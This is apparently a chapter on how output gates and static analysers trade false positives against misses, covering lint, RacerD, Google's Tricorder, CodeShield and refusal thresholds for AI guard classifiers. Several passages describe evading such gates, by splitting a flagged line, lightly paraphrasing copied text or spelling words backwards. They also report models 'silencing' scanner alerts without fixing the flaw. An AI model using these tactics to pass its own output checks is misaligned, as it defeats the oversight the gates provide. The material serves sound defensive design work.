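Le, Raad and colleagues report that Pulse-X, an analyser based on this logic, found 15 new and confirmed bugs in OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption. Moine and colleagues apply a similar logic to bug reports that a language model writes.

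### A theorem about a tool already in use

Incorrectness logic starts from a guarantee and leads to tools, whereas Facebook had its analyser RacerD before it had a guarantee for it. RacerD looks for data races in Java programs. A data race can occur when two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) use the same piece of memory, at least one of them writes to it, and no shared lock stops them from using it at the same time.

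RacerD's designers wanted reports that developers would act on, and accepted that the tool would miss some data races. Gorogiannis and colleagues write that Facebook's developers fixed more than 2,500 of the races it found. Two versions meant to miss fewer races raised too many false alarms, and neither went into production.

The designers had not proved any formal property of the analyser. After it had been in production for more than a year, Gorogiannis and colleagues tried to explain why its reports were so accurate. Their True Positives Theorem guarantees that, under certain assumptions, the analyser reports no false positives.

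The assumptions replace the real program with an idealised one. Wherever the real program tests a condition, the idealised program may take either branch. It also has no recursion, meaning no procedure calls itself.

The assumption about conditions is necessary because RacerD combines the results of different branches without tracking when the program takes each one. Suppose one thread writes to a variable only when a flag is on, and another writes to it only when the flag is off. If the flag never changes, the two threads can't both write to the variable, but RacerD may still report a race. The report would be correct for the idealised program, in which the flag has no effect. Facebook's Android engineers advised the team to focus on simpler locking, which most of their product code used and which rarely depends on such conditions.

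The ban on recursion exists because a procedure that calls itself forever makes the code after it unreachable. A race reported in that code would be a false positive, but the cause would be a failure to recognise the infinite recursion, which is a separate problem from detecting races.

Gorogiannis and colleagues describe the result as an under-approximation of an over-approximation. Ignoring the conditions adds behaviours that the real program may not have. The analyser reports only races that can occur within that larger set of behaviours.

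The theorem covers RacerDX, a modified version of RacerD. RacerD itself can still report false positives on artificial examples. In tests on real Java projects, RacerDX made between 10% and 57% fewer reports than RacerD. Some of the lost reports may have been genuine, and Gorogiannis and colleagues say that Facebook would need to know more about them before replacing a tool that worked well. The theorem still influenced RacerD's later design and guided new analysers at the company.

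RacerD's record is good evidence that a precision-first check can be useful, but weaker evidence of how many races the tool missed. Developers reported few misses in more than a year of use, but they could only report races they discovered some other way. Gorogiannis and colleagues also acknowledge that it is very easy to construct a race that RacerD misses. Facebook's developers had no reason to do this, but someone trying to get a harmful program past an output gate would.

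### What to do when neither proof is available

According to Cousot (2024), in *Calculational Design of [In]Correctness Transformational Program Logics by Abstract Interpretation*, incorrectness logic cannot sort every alarm from an over-approximating analyser into true and false ones. His example is a program that calculates a factorial. It starts with f = 1, then repeatedly multiplies f by n and lowers n by one until n is 0. If n starts below zero, the loop never ends.

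The rule to check is that f is positive when the program finishes. An interval analysis that allows any starting n is too imprecise to exclude a final value of zero or less, so it raises an alarm. The alarm is false, because the result is positive if n starts at zero or above, and the program never finishes if n starts below zero. Showing this requires a proof that the program doesn't reach the end when n starts below zero. Incorrectness logic can't supply that proof because it can prove only that a program reaches certain states, but Hoare's logic can. To avoid needing two logics, Cousot proposes extending incorrectness logic to also cover runs that never end.

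The objection is correct, but it matters less for a gate that blocks an output only once someone has proved that the alarm is true. The output passes by default, so no one has to show that the alarm is false.

Analysers therefore need a third verdict. Those that Klinger and colleagues tested can return "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". Over-approximation can show that there is no violation, and under-approximation can show that there is one. When either method fails to do so, its verdict is "unknown". The methods give these results for the loops above.

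| Program | Truth | Interval analysis | Search for a reachable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of one, n checked | Safe | Proves it safe | Finds no error |
| Steps of one, n unchecked | Unsafe | Raises an alarm | Proves a violation |
| Steps of two, stops at 10 | Safe | Raises an alarm | Finds no error |

Together, the two methods settle the first two cases. The third remains unknown because the interval analysis can't prove the program safe and the search has no violation to find. A checker could settle this case by detecting that the loop always ends after five passes and following all of them, but no checker can do the equivalent for every program.

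A gate can only pass or block, so its designer has to decide what it does with unknown cases. A gate that passes them is complete, because it blocks only proven violations, while a gate that blocks them is sound, because it passes only programs proved safe. Either gate can use the same pair of analysers. Passing is the right choice for the loop that moves in steps of two. But the analysers could give the same two results for a program whose bad write comes after a million iterations, and passing that program would miss a violation.

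Better analysis reduces the number of unknowns, and so reduces the errors of both gates. It need not take much computation on every program. In a study of processor memory, Monniaux and his co-workers first applied fast analyses that settled most questions, then sent the rest to a slower method that always gave an exact answer for their simplified model of the program. On many examples, the extra precision saved so much work later that the whole calculation finished sooner.

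All of this assumes that the analysers have no bugs. Klinger and colleagues compared six well-established ones on about 26,000 automatically generated programs and found that four gave wrong or imprecise verdicts. One test program counted from 0 to 100,000, and the property to check was that the counter never equalled 13. The verifier SMACK reported this false property as proven. To save time, it had replaced the large constant with 10, so the counter never reached 13. The same shortcut made it report a violation of a true property, that the counter did not equal 10 after the loop. Another tool, CBMC, which follows loops pass by pass, ran out of time before reaching 13, so it correctly answered "unknown".

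### Formal logic applied to a model's text

These methods work on programs because every program has an exact meaning. Ordinary prose does not, so several recent projects first have a language model translate it into formal statements that a computer can check. This step is usually called *autoformalization*, and *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) applies it to the instructions that govern AI agents. Commercial products use the approach too, including the automated reasoning checks in Amazon's Bedrock guardrails, which *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) cites.

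Suppose a shop gives refunds only for unopened goods bought within the past 30 days. A customer who bought headphones 20 days ago asks for a refund, and the shop's chatbot agrees. In the kind of system that *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) describes, a language model translates the rules, the known facts and the chatbot's answer into SMT-LIB, a standard notation for logical formulas. A program called Z3 then checks whether the formulas can all be true together. The answer is a violation if it contradicts the rules and facts, and correct if it follows from them. Neither applies here, because nobody has said whether the customer opened the box, so the result is "unknown".

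The solver's guarantee does not cover the translation of text into formulas. If the translator leaves out the word "unopened", the solver will validly prove that the customer is entitled to a refund, but under a rule the shop never made. If the translator reads "within 30 days" as "after 30 days", the solver will prove that a correct answer is a violation. Translation errors can therefore cause both misses and false positives, even if the solver never makes a mistake.

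*Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* focuses on the accuracy of translation. It trains a small model on translations by a larger one, using examples that a program generates from policy documents. The training data is cheap to produce because it needs no human annotation, but if the larger model mistranslates a certain kind of sentence, the smaller one may learn the same error.

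A designer can reduce the risk by translating the policy once, before the gate goes into use, so that experts have time to review the result. *interwhen* (2026) prepares its checks this way. A language model turns the policy's rules into a formal specification, then writes a checking program in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. The model must also prove that the program matches the specification. This rules out many programming errors, but it can't show whether the specification matches the policy, because the model wrote both the specification and the program. The paper acknowledges that reviewing such checks by hand requires expertise and is especially difficult when a policy has many rules.

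Even with a perfect translation of the policy, the gate must still interpret each new answer, and no expert can review those interpretations in time. Interpretation is easiest when the answer is already close to formal language. *Safe* (2025) checks a model's mathematical reasoning one step at a time. When the model transforms an inequality, for example, the system takes the old inequality as given and uses Lean to verify a proof of the new one. The translating model's prompt also states that some steps need no check and that Lean may be unable to handle others. A missing proof is not evidence of a mistake, so a gate that blocked every unproved step would also block correct reasoning.

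When the system checks ordinary prose, its false positive rate depends on the translator as well as the solver. If the translator made one permitted answer in a hundred look like a violation, the gate would have a 1% false positive rate even with a perfect solver, and each wrong block would come with a valid formal proof. The gate in the first table had the same false positive rate, and more than half of its blocks were wrong.

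## Pattern checks in the style of lint

Most of the checks that programmers run every day search a program's text for patterns that often accompany mistakes and report every match. Programmers call the tools that do this linters, after lint, which Stephen Johnson wrote at Bell Labs to check C programs. Linters don't prove that a program is safe or that a bug is real, which takes more elaborate tools.

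### Checking form instead of behaviour

Johnson (1978), in *Lint, a C Program Checker*, acknowledged that no checker could discover every fact about a program that would be useful to lint. His example was whether a program ever calls `exit`, the function that ends it, which is a form of the halting problem. Lint therefore checks how a program is written, which an algorithm can always determine, rather than what the program does.

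To find unused functions, for example, lint looks for any mention of each function and reports the functions that have none. A program can't call a function it never mentions, so these reports are correct as long as lint has the whole program. Lint treats every function the program mentions as used, so it misses functions that the program mentions but never calls.

Other rules make both kinds of error. One looks for variables that a program uses before giving them a value. Lint reports a local variable if its first use appears earlier in the file than its first assignment, without working out the order in which the lines run. This is quick, but gives the wrong answer for both of these fragments.

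```
    goto set;
show:
    printf("%d", x);
    return;
set:
    x = 1;
    goto show;
```

```
if (ready)
    x = 1;
printf("%d", x);
```

The first fragment jumps down to `set`, gives `x` a value, and jumps back up to print it. This code is correct, but lint reports an error because the printing comes before the assignment in the file. Johnson accepted such false alarms because, he argued, most people would consider these programs badly written anyway. The second fragment gives `x` a value only if `ready` is true, and otherwise prints whatever was in memory. Lint misses this error because the assignment comes before the printing in the file.

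Johnson cared about precision, although he did not use the word. He wrote that warnings about possible bugs are acceptable only in proportion to the share of them that turn out to be real bugs. When that share is too small, he wrote, the warnings lose credibility and hide the important ones. He also suppressed some correct reports. Programs that generate C code can produce hundreds of statements that never run, and lint doesn't normally list these because the user can do nothing about them. He kept another noisy check, for functions that return a value on some paths but not on others, because it had found some serious bugs.

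Lint also relies on the programmer's cooperation. If a line stores a number where C expects a memory address, lint reports it. But if the programmer adds a cast, a notation that tells the compiler to treat the number as an address, lint normally accepts the line, because the cast shows that the programmer meant it. An output gate can't safely do the same, since a model could get a forbidden program through by marking it as intentional.

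### A rule over a syntax tree

*Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (Horváth, Kovács and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest way modern linters can match patterns, which is to split a program into tokens (names, numbers, symbols and so on) and search the sequence. A more precise method is to search the abstract syntax tree, a diagram of the program's structure that a compiler builds from the tokens. In `execute(query, limit + 1)`, the tree shows that the plus sign belongs to the second argument. A search for `execute` followed by a plus sign would miss that distinction.

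Suppose we want to catch programs that let a stranger tamper with a database query. Programmers often cause this problem by joining fixed text to something the user typed. A rule for it might look like this:

```
call
    function name:   execute
    first argument:  an addition (+) that contains a variable
```

The rule matches the following Python program.

```
name = input("Name: ")
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
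```

This is a true hit. If a user types `' OR '1'='1`, the query selects every row where the name is empty or 1 equals 1, which is every row, so the database returns all its users. The usual fix is to put a placeholder in the query and pass the name separately, so that the database never treats it as part of the command.

The rule also matches this program, which is harmless.

```
if archive:
    table = "old_users"
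else:
    table = "users"
db.execute("SELECT * FROM " + table)
```

The warning is a false alarm, because the variable can hold only two values, both written by the programmer. It is also hard to clear by using a placeholder, since databases generally don't accept one for a table name.

The third program does exactly the same thing as the first, but the rule does not match it.

```
name = input("Name: ")
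query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

The addition is now on a separate line, so the first argument of `execute` is just a variable. Widening the rule to cover every call whose first argument is not fixed text would catch this program, but it would also flag one that stored the harmless query `"SELECT * FROM users"` in a variable before running it. Horváth and colleagues explain that the values of variables are hard to reason about using the tree alone. Analysers that follow values through a program can tell all three fragments apart, but they take longer and have to over-approximate or under-approximate in harder cases.

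Such simple methods work as well as they do partly because people write fairly simple code. Horváth and colleagues point out that programs with complicated dependencies are rare because programmers also find them hard to understand, and so avoid writing them. As with RacerD, this tendency does not help against an attacker.

### An exact check of the wrong thing

The rule about `execute` is decidable, meaning that a checker can determine without error whether any given program contains a matching call. If the policy were "no call to `execute` may contain such an addition", the checker would enforce it exactly. But the designer's real policy is that no stranger should be able to alter a query, and the checker is neither sound nor complete for that policy.

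A list of banned phrases can block harmless text, as the word "detonator" did in the quarry safety manual, and it can also miss forbidden text. Suppose the operator of a health chatbot bans the phrase "you have cancer" to stop it from diagnosing users. The gate would still pass the diagnosis "Your scan shows a malignant tumour". Adding "malignant tumour" to the list would stop that answer, but would also block an explanation of what the term means.

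The gate would score perfect accuracy in a test if the testers labelled each answer by whether it contained a listed phrase. Its errors would appear only if they labelled each answer by whether it contained a diagnosis. Readers therefore need to know which policy the testers used before relying on a precision or recall figure.

A phrase list works well when the designer wants to block the phrase itself. In a book chapter on static analysis (examining programs without running them), Google describes an automatic check that rejects a code change if its description contains "DO NOT SUBMIT". Programmers write those words to mark a change that isn't ready, so the check blocks almost exactly what it is meant to block.

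### How many false alarms programmers will accept

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) gives detailed evidence of what happens when pattern checks are wrong. It describes three failed attempts to bring FindBugs, a tool that looks for bug patterns in compiled Java programs, into the company's daily work.

In 2006, Google began running FindBugs every night and listing the results on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard. The team then began filing bug reports for the most important warnings, and in May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing warnings. They examined 3,954 and filed bug reports for 44%, but fixed only 16%. Many of the warnings described real bugs that weren't worth fixing.

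The third attempt put the warnings into code review, where a second programmer reads each change before it joins the shared code. Google abandoned this version in 2011 because developers had lost confidence in the results and each could filter the warnings differently. *Tricorder*, by Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, reports that by 2014 only 35 developers ran FindBugs from the command line, and 20 of those did so only once.

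Google's engineers concluded that they had been counting the wrong errors and began to measure "effective false positives", reports on which the developer takes no positive action. Unlike the ordinary count of false positives, this one includes correct reports that developers ignore and leaves out incorrect reports that they act on.

A correct report can be an effective false positive if the developer misunderstands it. One Google check flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a function for formatting text. The function recognised only the placeholder `%s`, but some programmers used other placeholders, one for each argument, and complained that the check was wrong. The team received about one of these complaints a week, and the check was right every time. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the check's message to say that only `%s` would work.

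Conversely, an incorrect report doesn't count against the tool if the developer makes the suggested change anyway. Google's book chapter gives the example of a Java function named `contains`, which searches a table's values, although many programmers expect it to search the keys. A programmer who used it correctly may still accept the suggestion to write `containsValue` because the longer name is clearer.

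Google requires checks that comment during code review to produce fewer than 10% effective false positives. Sadowski says she chose the figure somewhat arbitrarily, but that it seems to suit developers and matches the limit at other companies. Checks in the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, must produce no effective false positives, because they stop the build until the programmer fixes the reported line. Google's Java and C++ compilers don't show ordinary warnings, because the company found that developers ignored them.

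Google enforces the limit for code review with buttons. Beside each comment from Tricorder, its platform for these checks, a developer can click "Not useful" and a reviewer can click "Please fix". The author of the change can also apply a suggested correction. If N, P and A are the numbers of clicks on these three options, then

not-useful rate = N / (N + P + A).

In the 2015 account, a check with a "Not useful" rate of 10% or more went on probation, and the team might switch it off at once if the rate rose above 25%. By 2018, the team was disabling checks above 10% until their authors improved them. Tricorder then received about 250 "Not useful" clicks a day, compared with more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks and about 3,000 applied corrections, for an overall "Not useful" rate of about 3%.

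That figure probably makes the checks look better than they are. A comment that a developer ignores is an effective false positive by Google's definition, but the formula does not count it. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge in *Tricorder* that developers may ignore findings instead of clicking, and that many fix problems without using the buttons, which biases the rate the other way. They treat clicks as a good signal of annoyance, and the rate is better evidence of annoyance than of how often the checks are right.

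### The same reports in a different place

Facebook's experience suggests that false positives were only part of the problem. Its engineers first ran their analyser Infer, which includes RacerD, once a night on the whole Android app. They had worked to get the false positive rate below what they believed was 20%. They then assigned 20 to 30 of the reported issues to the developers best placed to resolve them, but the developers fixed almost none.

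The engineers then ran Infer on each proposed change and posted its reports during code review. The fix rate rose to more than 70%, although the analysis and its false positive rate had not changed. Developers explained that a report on old code made them stop their current work and recall a different problem, often in code that wasn't theirs. During review, they were already thinking about the lines that Infer reported on.

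This was a change in practice at one company, not a controlled experiment, but a rise in the fix rate from near zero to 70% is too large to dismiss easily. It shows that a low fix rate doesn't prove a check is imprecise. It also weakens the case for judging a check by what developers do with its reports, since the same report can be an effective false positive or a useful one depending on when developers see it.

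### Why a check that blocks must be right more often

When a check is only advisory, a person reads each report and can reject it. Suppose a check makes 100 reports a day, of which 10 are wrong. If the reports are review comments, developers spend time reading and dismissing the wrong ones. If they are build errors, the wrong ones stop ten correct changes a day until someone rewrites working code or switches the check off. A check that blocks needs to be more precise before anyone turns it on, because no one filters out its mistakes before they take effect.

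Blocking also makes a check's mistakes harder to measure. Developers can ignore a wrong comment, and Google can count how often they do. But if a check fails the build, they must change the code whether or not the check is right. Every report then leads to action, so the count of effective false positives no longer distinguishes good checks from bad ones. Designers therefore have to measure precision while the check is still advisory, or by examining a sample of what it would have blocked. At Google, some checks began as optional advice and became standard after developers came to trust them, and the Tricorder team runs new checks on existing code and inspects a sample of the results by hand.

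Some patterns are precise enough to use for blocking. Java programs at Google use a function called `checkNotNull` to confirm that a value exists. Its first argument should be the value and its second an error message, but programmers sometimes swap them and write `checkNotNull("uid was null", uid)`. The function then tests the message, which always exists, so the test can never fail. A rule can find this mistake from the syntax tree alone by looking for fixed text as the first argument, and every call it matches is useless. Google made this the first check in Error Prone, its extension to the Java compiler, after correcting the existing mistakes in its code.

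Few faults can be detected this reliably. Sadowski and colleagues concede that Google's criteria exclude many serious problems from the compiler because no check can always detect them correctly. Google shows some of those problems in code review instead, where a person decides. Teams can also have a check block changes to their own project, and they usually ask for this when they have written a highly specific check with no false positives.

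The standard of zero is also not absolute. Sadowski and colleagues note that a check may be wrong about oddly constructed programs that nobody at the company writes. Such a check isn't complete in the strict sense, and its record would not carry over to a model that wrote code in a different style.

Facebook's engineers accepted more false positives from their security tool, Zoncolan, than from checks on style or crashes, because a missed security flaw could do more harm by exposing users' data. Zoncolan looks for paths by which a stranger's data could reach a sensitive part of the website, such as the code that deletes an account. For many of its reports, a security engineer on duty examined the alarm first and blocked the change if the flaw was real. Only the categories with the most reliable reports went straight to the developers, as comments on their changes. Human review let Facebook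 catch more flaws without rejecting correct code solely because the tool had flagged it, but it required enough experts to check the alarms.

### Scanners for code that models write

Meta, formerly Facebook, later applied pattern checks to the output of language models. *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Insecure Code Detector, which has 189 rules for 50 kinds of insecure practice in eight programming languages. Some rules match the structure of the code and others its text. The detector flags risky practices, such as calling a C function that copies text without checking its length, but does not determine whether an attacker could exploit the program.

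To test the detector, they hand-labelled 50 model-written pieces of code in each language. It had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. Meta then built CodeShield, a filter that uses the detector to intercept insecure code before it goes into use. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) recommends CodeShield for any Llama model that writes production code, but warns that it won't detect every insecure practice. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes a first scan that takes about 60 milliseconds, followed by an analysis of about 300 milliseconds for code that the first scan flags. Both papers repeat the 96% and 79% figures.

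Those figures are a weak guide to CodeShield's performance as a gate. Bhatt and colleagues ran the detector on open-source code, found places where it reported a problem, and wrote test prompts that asked models to continue or recreate that code. The models were therefore likely to make the kinds of mistake that the rules already covered, which would raise the measured recall.

The 96% precision also depends on the base rate in the sample. If a third of the labelled pieces were insecure, a precision of 96% and a recall of 79% imply a false positive rate of about 1.6%. At the same recall and false positive rate, precision would fall to about 33% if only one output in a hundred were insecure. A low false positive rate is also hard to maintain with many rules. If each of 189 rules wrongly flagged one secure output in 10,000, and no two rules flagged the same one, the full set would flag 1.9%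 of secure outputs.

*STELP* (2026) reports lower scores for CodeShield on InjectedHumanEval, a test that mixes malicious programs with harmless ones. CodeShield blocked 68% of the malicious programs and allowed 93% of the harmless ones. If 1% of programs were malicious, only about 9% of its blocks would be correct. The paper promotes a competing tool, which allows only programs written in an approved subset of the language, and reports that this tool blocked every malicious program and allowed 98.1% of the harmless ones. Someone without a stake in the result should repeat the comparison. The test also uses malicious code, while Meta designed CodeShield's rules to find careless code.

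The most informative recent evidence concerns Semgrep and Bandit, two widely used scanners that match patterns in a program's syntax. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) tested both scanners on Python programs written by three models. They judged the programs' security independently of the scanners, using security tests, real attacks on running servers, or a language model whose verdicts they had checked against human judgments.

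On SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 tasks, the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. Many of the weaknesses in these tasks have no pattern that a scanner could match. For example, a program may omit the check on whether a user is allowed to see a file, which leaves no suspicious line for a scanner to find. The 5.6% can't be compared directly with Meta's 79%, because Meta drew its test from faults that its scanner could recognise, and SecEvalPlus was not built that way.

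A second set of tasks, BaxBench, shows how false alarms affect the code a model writes. Each task asks for a server program that accepts connections from any network address, because the program runs inside a container (an isolated package of software) and the tests have to reach it from outside. Semgrep's rule against this setting makes sense for many programs but is wrong for these. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep on the code as the model wrote it. Whenever Semgrep raised an alert, they removed the flagged line, added the alert to the prompt, and let the model continue. In 79 of 83 cases, the model removed the required setting, which typically made the server unreachable.

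The prompt instructed the models to follow an alert only if it didn't conflict with the task, but they followed almost every alert, so their responses gave no sign that the rule was a poor fit. Google's developers, by contrast, ignored reports they considered wrong, which protected their code and showed the company which checks to retire.

Alerts did help in a more suitable setting. On RiskyPy, which includes only tasks where a scanner had flagged a model's solution, the same method raised the share of programs from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. But scanner results overstated such gains. In all 12 comparisons on RiskyPy, the methods that used a scanner significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts, while the independent judge found a significant improvement in security in only two.

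A designer who lets a model revise a blocked program until it passes the gate should expect the same problem. In the earlier database example, moving the addition to its own line would satisfy the rule but leave the flaw in place. Lunghi and colleagues call a case "silenced" when the alert disappears but the program is still insecure. A pass after several rounds of revision is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a pass on the first attempt.

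A second language model could read each alert together with the task and discard the false alarms. Suppose it reviewed the 1,890 outputs that the gate in the first table blocked, and dismissed 90% of the 990 wrong blocks and 5% of the 900 correct ones. Precision would rise from 48% to about 90%, while recall would fall from 90% to 85.5%. The second model could not recover violations that the scanner missed, because it would review only the alerts. On SecEvalPlus, even a perfect reviewer would leave more than 94% of the insecure programs undetected.

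The BaxBench result is evidence against giving this job to the model that writes the code, at least through a single sentence in a prompt. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out alerts that conflict with the task before the model receives them. A separate reviewer that only filters alerts might do better, but its errors would need to be measured on the kind of code the gate will receive.

### Filters that block copied text

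Pattern matching can also stop a model from reproducing text it saw in training, such as a chapter of a novel or someone else's code. The simplest filter stores every run of, say, 50 words from the protected texts and blocks any output that contains one of them. This exactly enforces the policy "copy no 50 words in a row from these texts". Two people rarely write the same 50 words independently, so a match is also strong evidence of copying.

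A match with a stored text isn't always evidence of harm. The preamble to the United States Constitution is 52 words long, so if it were among the stored texts, the filter would block it when a pupil asked to see it. A designer can remove stored texts that anyone may copy, but must first identify them.

Light paraphrasing can defeat the filter. Changing every fiftieth word of a copied 1,000-word passage alters only 20 words, but it leaves no unbroken run longer than 49 and so hides the whole passage. A translation into French would share almost no runs with the original. A user could also ask for each word spelled backwards and then restore the text, one of the reversible transformations that Glukhov and colleagues describe.

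Shortening the run to five words would catch the lightly edited passage, but it would also block ordinary phrases such as "at the end of the". For program code, a filter could compare syntax trees and ignore variable names, so that renaming variables would no longer hide a copy. But `total = price * quantity` would then match `area = width * height`, and separate implementations of longer textbook routines would match too.

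Exact matching is most useful when the harm depends on the exact string, as with a password, which no longer opens the account if one character is changed. It is less useful for novels, because a paraphrase may still infringe the author's rights.

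## Where to set the threshold for refusing

A pattern check either finds a match or doesn't, but a trained classifier can give each output a score between 0 and 1. The designer then has to choose how high the score must be for the gate to block the output. Suppose for now that the scores are calibrated, so that an output with score p has probability p of being forbidden. The best threshold then depends on how much harm it does to block an allowed output and how much it does to let a forbidden one through.

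### A threshold from the costs of the errors

Let C_wrong be the cost of blocking a permitted output and C_miss the cost of passing a forbidden one, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. If the gate blocks an output with score p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C_wrong. If it passes the output, the expected cost is pC_miss. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle that a classifier should choose the verdict with the lowest expected cost. The gate should therefore block when (1 − p)C_wrong is less than pC_miss, which rearranges to

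p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the designer doesn't need to express either in money.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a wrongful block | Block when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1/19 | 95% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

Refusing only when the probability of a violation is above 95% minimises expected harm if a wrongful block is 19 times as harmful as a missed violation. That ratio is plausible for some rules, such as one requiring a hospital's chatbot to avoid a flippant tone, where a miss is one tactless sentence but a wrongful block might withhold the correct dose of a medicine. It is much less plausible for a rule against instructions for making a bomb, where a miss could do far more harm than a wrongful block. In that case, the threshold that minimises expected harm is well below 50%.

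A high threshold can also be right if another safeguard reduces the harm from misses. Suppose a missed violation and a wrongful block would do equal harm, but a clerk reviews every payment that an agent requests and stops 18 of every 19 forbidden ones that the classifier passes. The expected harm from a miss falls to 1/19 of its original value, and the best threshold rises from 50% to 95%. This works only if the clerk is good at catching the payments that fool the classifier. If a convincing fake invoice deceives both, the miss does as much harm as before.

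At the other extreme, the formula can lead to more blocking than any designer would accept. If one output in 10,000 is forbidden and a miss is more than 9,999 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is lower than the base rate. The gate would then block every output about which the classifier had no evidence either way. A designer who believes that a miss is that bad has a strong reason to find additional safeguards, because the gate alone would make the model nearly useless.

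The threshold applies to each block, while precision is an average over all of them. Suppose a gate blocks 80 outputs that each score 99% and 20 that each score 80%. Its expected precision is 95.2%, although a fifth of its blocks have only an 80% chance of being right. A policy of "95% of blocks must be correct" is therefore weaker than "block only when the probability of a violation exceeds 95%", and a designer should state which one the gate follows.

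### How low the false positive rate has to be

In the first table, more than half of the gate's blocks were wrong at a false positive rate of 1%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the same problem in software that looks for break-ins on a computer network. Its example is a small network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If the detector catches both and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, it gives about three alarms a day, two of them real. If it raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, it gives about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real.

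Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits an intrusion detector far more than its ability to catch intrusions. He also doubted that a security officer would keep investigating alarms if half of them were false. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to support this, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts are false.

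Suppose one output in 10,000 is forbidden and an output gate has 90% recall. In a million outputs, the gate blocks 90 of the 100 forbidden ones.

| False positive rate | Wrongful blocks per million outputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 2.3% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 15% |
| 0.0005% | 5 | 95% |

Raising recall to 100% would barely improve precision, which would rise only from 15% to 17% at a false positive rate of 0.05%. The first two rates match the shares of traffic that two generations of Anthropic's classifiers refused, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Those shares include correct refusals, so they aren't measured false positive rates.

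We can also express the requirement as the strength of evidence needed for a single block. Before the gate examines an output, the odds that it is forbidden are 1 to 9,999. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Raising the odds that far requires evidence about 190,000 times as likely to come from a forbidden output as from a permitted one.

Some guard models produce scores that ignore the base rate. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) calculates LLaDA-Guard's probability as if safe and unsafe texts were equally common. Before using such a score in the cost formula, a designer must correct it for the expected base rate. If one output in 10,000 is forbidden, a score perfectly calibrated for equally common safe and unsafe texts must reach about 99.9995% to mean a 95% chance of a violation.

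### Capping one error when costs have no price

Often nobody can say how many wrongful refusals would be as bad as one dangerous answer. Neyman–Pearson classification avoids the question by capping one error rate and minimizing the other within that limit. For example, the designer might allow the classifier to block at most 0.05% of permitted outputs and then look for the highest recall it can achieve.

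The Neyman–Pearson lemma, published in 1933, shows how to do this. For each output, we divide its probability among forbidden outputs by its probability among permitted ones. We then block the outputs with the highest ratios until we reach the cap. Suppose, for example, that outputs fall into four groups.

| Group | Share of forbidden outputs | Share of permitted outputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
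| A | 40% | 0.01% | 4,000 |
| B | 30% | 0.04% | 750 |
| C | 25% | 1% | 25 |
| D | 5% | 98.95% | 0.05 |

Under a cap of 0.05%, the gate can block groups A and B, for a recall of 70%. No other choice gives higher recall, because replacing part of either group with outputs from C or D would catch fewer violations for the same number of wrongful blocks. But if only one output in 10,000 is forbidden, the gate's precision is about 12%.

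LLaDA-Guard estimates this ratio directly. It hides words in the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. Its score is the difference between the two results. Lek and colleagues point out that thresholding the exact ratio would give the best possible test, but LLaDA-Guard only estimates the ratio, so the lemma doesn't guarantee that its gate is the best available.

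Capping the false positive rate can make a classifier miss many more unsafe texts. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect unsafe prompts and responses, and tested it with and without written reasoning before each verdict. At the usual threshold of 50%, the model with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold to limit false positives to 1%, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe texts, while the model without reasoning caught 40.0%.

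Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but it also pushed scores towards 0 and 1. In one example, the model first gave a safe text a 9% probability of being unsafe, then 99% by the end of its reasoning. When mistakes score as high as correct verdicts, no threshold can separate them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found the same problem in a guard that reads both text and images, with 99.8% of its scores at almost exactly 0 or 1. Chegini and colleagues recovered much of the lost recall by combining the scores from the two versions of their model.

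These results show that accuracy poorly predicts how a classifier will perform under a strict cap. Even a 1% false positive rate is about 2,000 times too high to reach the 95% precision in the example above, although classifiers may have a lower rate on ordinary traffic than on these difficult benchmarks.

### Leaving doubtful cases to someone else

The cost formula assumes that the gate must either pass or block an output. Chow's rule adds a third choice, abstaining and referring the output to a person or a better classifier. The rule comes from *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that the classifier should abstain whenever the expected cost of its best verdict is higher than the cost of abstaining.

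Let the cost of a referral be R, including the reviewer's time, the delay to the user and any mistakes the reviewer makes. The gate should then:

- pass the output if pC_miss is at most R;
- block it if (1 − p)C_wrong is at most R;
- refer it otherwise.

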